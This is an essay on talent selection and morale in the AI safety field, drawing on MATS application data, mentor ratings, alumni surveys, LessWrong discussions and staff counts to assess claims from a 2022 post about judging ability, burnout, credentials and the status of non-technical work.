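An anonymous senior researcher sent Chan a rough test of first impressions. The researcher listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who already cared about AI safety, guessed how promising each had seemed at the time, and rated how promising each seemed now. On a ten-point scale, the changes averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 1.37. Most scores lay between 5 and 8, so an error of that size could move someone from the bottom of the usual range to the middle. Of the two people who now looked best, one had at first seemed somewhat above average and the other below average.

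The researcher reconstructed those first impressions from memory, so the numbers are imprecise. If they are roughly right, first impressions are a poor way to identify the few people the threshold rule is supposed to keep, though they are not too harsh on average.

A single meeting also gives much less evidence than the 6–12 months Larsen and colleagues had in mind. Beth Barnes, who ran ARC's evaluations project, added her own experience to Chan's essay. Even after long work trials, she had felt very uncertain about most hiring decisions. She usually wanted to know how fast someone would grow, which is harder to judge than their current ability. Results also seemed to depend on whether people came into the office and how much attention she gave them.

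In late 2024, a LessWrong user reviewing Chan's essay wrote that it had become more relevant. The reviewer said that progress in AI was attracting more newcomers while mentors were moving to their own research, so the field relied more on systems and rules of thumb to judge people.

### What MATS found in its applications

MATS, for example, has become more selective. By its own account, it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, when it had 98 fellows and 57 mentors. The summer 2026 cohort was its largest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. About 2,200 people applied, and roughly one in 18 got an offer. A language model screened and scored the applications, and only about 600 applicants reached the mentors.

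These last details come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of several cohorts' records. The data look internal, but the analysis is not on MATS's website. Its most useful part compares what applicants submitted with how mentors later rated those who got in. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026) covers a standard coding test, and *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) covers that test along with education, experience and, in the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores.

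| Cohort | Chance that an admitted applicant outscored a rejected one on the coding test | Correlation of test score with mentors' ratings | Variation in ratings that the application explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 71% | −0.11 | 8% |
| 8.0 | 70% | −0.18 | 34% |
| 9.0 | 78% | +0.02 | 26% |

The test helped predict who got in but not who did well. The whole application predicted performance only slightly better. If the scores follow bell curves, explaining 26% of the variation corresponds to picking the higher-rated of two fellows about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance.

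These figures cannot show that the rejected applicants were just as good. Mentors rate only the people they admit, and someone admitted with a poor test score probably had other strengths, which hides any link between the test and performance. A mentor's rating after a few months also doesn't measure how someone's career turns out. Still, the analysis recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight, which is the kind of correction that follows from sudo's argument.

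There are also signs that some rejections were mistakes. Mentors ranked 188 applicants for summer 2026, and 86 of them had applied in an earlier round. According to *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026), mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers. Some returning applicants must have improved, but the strongest rejected applicants may be the most likely to reapply. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (2026) reports that 14 trainees of the researcher Neel Nanda failed the central screen, and that mentors still ranked eight of them, mostly through Nanda's separate process. This group is far too small to give a general rate of false rejection, and its members already had a mentor's attention.

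Hiring managers report a similar difficulty. MATS interviewed 23 managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and some said that a three-month project is often too short to tell whether a researcher is truly independent or does well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week work trials, which is close to what a commenter on sudo's post had proposed. Shorter trials would let them see four or five times as many candidates, but each judgment would be less reliable.

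People who watch the same fellows can also disagree completely. In a LessWrong exchange, one critic thought it obvious that the median MATS participant had been getting worse. Someone from MATS answered that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had consistently improved. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* (2026) gives little support to either view. The average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten over four cohorts, and coding scores, as the table shows, predict ratings poorly. The critic's answer to the ratings was that more of the mentors now wanted little besides machine-learning skill. Still, both people were confident and at least one was wrong about a group they both knew well, which gives some support to sudo's charge of overconfidence.

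Most people who get into MATS stay in the field. A 2024 survey of early alumni found that 49% were working or interning on alignment and another 29% were doing independent research. MATS later reported that 80% of pre-2025 alumni were working on AI safety or security, and it now reports 75% for everyone who finished before 2026. The two later figures cover different groups, so they do not show a decline. Nobody seems to have tracked the people MATS rejected, so how much talent it loses is unknown.

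### Is ability still treated as fixed?

Nobody has measured how often people in the field talk about ability as if it were fixed, so the evidence is indirect. Some of the public language is encouraging. MATS (2026) invites technical applicants who have never done machine learning, and Chan wrote that he knew many people who had gone from little maths or computer science to original research within a few years, mainly by teaching themselves.

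Barnes is his best example. She spent most of a research internship stuck on what turned out to be a simple bug of her own, and concluded that she was not suited to technical research. Later she almost had a panic attack when a friend gave her a practice coding interview. She got better partly by learning to use simple tools she understood and by working with people with strong reputations and finding that she was not much slower than they were.

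But the community still sorts people by type. MATS divides researchers into Iterators, who run experiments on an existing agenda; Connectors, who come up with new agendas; and Amplifiers, who manage and support other people's research. It uses these labels to describe what employers need, and it believes people can develop research taste, the knack of choosing promising problems. The critic of MATS's selection doubted that the types were real but agreed that people can often learn taste on the job.

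Worries about raw intelligence also continue to cause the kind of discouragement that sudo described. One LessWrong reader had scored 160 on the US law school admission test, which they converted to an IQ of about 120. They remembered reading that LessWrong users reported an average of 137, and wondered whether there was any point in trying to help with AI safety. They had interviewed with several organisations without success and thought the money might do more good if it went to someone more talented. That average was self-reported, and neither number is strong evidence of whether they could do the work.

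People who could improve also need somewhere to do it, and the managers MATS interviewed said there were too few senior people to supervise juniors, so many organisations hired only those who needed almost no supervision. They also thought AI tools were raising the standard juniors had to meet. Experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and produce something that others have to rewrite. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Sudo wanted people to have more time to show what they could become, but the job market now gives them less.

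### Burnout

Nobody appears to have published a sound survey of burnout among alignment researchers, before or after 2022. Without one, we cannot tell whether burnout has become more or less common, let alone whether hints about ability cause it.

Personal accounts of depression point to several causes. Barnes was depressed as an undergraduate, when she felt she was barely scraping by, which fits sudo's hypothesis fairly well. Chan was depressed in 2020 and 2021, and he blamed the pandemic and not enjoying his research. Taking a leave of absence and changing jobs helped him recover.

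Someone else quit a cybersecurity job in autumn 2022 and took a grant to spend a year learning alignment research. They had wanted to work on something that almost nobody had noticed. Then ChatGPT came out, and soon organisations were telling them in rejection emails that each opening drew 400 to 700 applications. More than a year later, they were doing occasional temporary work and sometimes reaching final interviews, but could not tell whether persisting was wise or was leading them towards permanent unemployment. Their problem was a shortage of jobs, which more belief in their ability would not have fixed.

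A separate argument concerns psychosis and other serious crises among Bay Area rationalists. In 2025 one LessWrong user accused the community of being blasé about what they saw as its high rate of psychosis, and suspected that drastic changes to people's self-image were partly to blame. A person who had helped to run CFAR, and had spent over 200 hours on such cases, suggested that many of the crises had happened at the community's edge, in group houses of mostly unemployed people who lacked the steadying influence of a job at an established organisation or a company like Google. Others thought that people prone to instability were more likely to join in the first place, or that people neglected sleep, health and friends in their urge to save the world.

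None of them had rates to compare, and the person from CFAR had mostly stopped keeping track around 2018. Psychosis also differs from burnout. But if unemployment at the edge is even part of the explanation, sudo's call for bigger bets carries a risk the post does not mention. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as the whole field employed in 2025. If most of them keep trying to find work in the field, a lot of people will be at the edge.

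In 2023 sudo called for a designated contact for depressed EAs. Two years later, the person from CFAR guessed that almost nobody, and perhaps nobody, saw looking after the rationalist community as their main duty. This is a related gap in an overlapping community, and apparently it had not been filled.

### Credentials and bigger bets

Degrees seem to matter less than sudo feared, but personal connections have taken their place. The people MATS interviewed put the most weight on having worked with a candidate or on a strong reference from a colleague they trusted, well ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. Alex Altair, a researcher who had recently been choosing members for a new team, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet.

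A trusted colleague who has watched someone work for months probably knows more about their ability than anyone could infer from the name of their university. But newcomers first need access to such a colleague. One of sudo's commenters had worried that people would ask whether someone of high status believed in them, which is a sensible question when selection relies on references. References may also help applicants get selected more than they predict performance. In the selection analysis, a reference from an AI safety organisation was the type most strongly associated with mentors' choices, but it was only modestly associated with later ratings, and other parts of the application accounted for most of that association.

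The fellowships are becoming credentials too. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 chose research or technical skill and 30 chose a stronger résumé. Only 123 people answered, and they were probably more successful and engaged than other alumni. However, an applicant's track record is informative, since reviewers' scores for applicants' publications were the most consistent predictor of both mentors' ratings and later papers.

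*My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) describes one successful application. The applicant had no machine-learning experience on their résumé, scored 435 out of 600 on a coding test, and was rejected by eight of the nine mentor groups they applied to, as well as by two other fellowships. The ninth group, OpenAI's safety team, accepted them after a 25-minute interview, and they dropped out of a master's programme to join. They advise others to apply even if they feel unqualified and to expect luck to play a large part, which is close to Chan's advice. However, they already had three papers in mathematics and planning and an internship at a well-known technology company.

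It is harder to say whether people attempt more ambitious work once they are in. MATS reports that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni helped to found AI safety or security start-ups that are still active, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. These are the sort of bets sudo had in mind. But one mentor who walked around a MATS poster session thought a large majority of the projects were shallow. The mentor saw a problem with incentives, since fellows may do better by finishing something easy to show an employer than by spending three months thinking, even when their mentor would prefer the thinking. For the next cohort, the mentor chose people who seemed happy to sit and think. An applicant with no PhD and no technical skills replied that they had struggled to find mentors with room for that kind of work.

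### Is leaving research still a demotion?

The threshold rule would hurt less if non-technical work were as respected as technical work. There is certainly more non-technical work now. According to a count of staff at AI safety organisations, the number of full-time technical staff grew from about 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, while the number in policy and other non-technical work grew from about 100 to 500. The 2022 technical figure matches the guess that Linch recalled in a comment on the Buying Time post. The totals are rough because, as readers pointed out, the count leaves out people who do safety research elsewhere and includes staff at broad institutes who work on other things.

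By that count, non-technical work grew from a quarter of the field to 45%. About 100 of the technical staff in 2025 worked at organisations that mainly test models for dangerous abilities, and Larsen and colleagues had listed such testing as a way of buying time. If those jobs and all the non-technical ones count as buying time, they make up just over half of the field, within the 40–60% range that the Buying Time post recommended. Counting them all is generous, since plenty of policy research delays nothing. Even so, the field's make-up has moved towards the advice that upset sudo.

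Evaluation work is clearly respected. Barnes presented running ARC's evaluations project as proof that she had recovered from her setbacks. In one of them, an AI lab declined to renew her fixed-term post and offered her a very junior operations job, so in that case at least, moving from research to operations was a demotion.

Operations work may still have lower status than research. In spring 2026, organisations were struggling to fill senior operations jobs and roles in recruiting and training newcomers. Many of the students who run university AI safety groups still hoped to become researchers, partly because technical jobs tend to pay more, and few training programmes catered for anyone else. MATS (2026) has since added a track for people who want to found organisations or build the field. The shortage of candidates gives those who apply more bargaining power, but it may also be a sign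 that ambitious people still rank these jobs below research.

### Did the post cause any of this?

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, 17 days after sudo's post, is a more obvious cause of most of the changes. The surge in applicants, the new government institutes and much of the demand for policy staff came after that release. The Lightcone offices, a shared workspace in Berkeley, closed in 2023 for reasons other than the post. MATS's doubts about its coding test came from its own records.

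The clearest trace of the post is in Chan's list of related work, where it appears with several essays on modesty and underconfidence. Chan thanked Barnes, not sudo, for inspiring his essay. Sudo approved of the essay and was still making the same point in 2024, when they asked a researcher who felt unsuited to the work how sure the researcher was.
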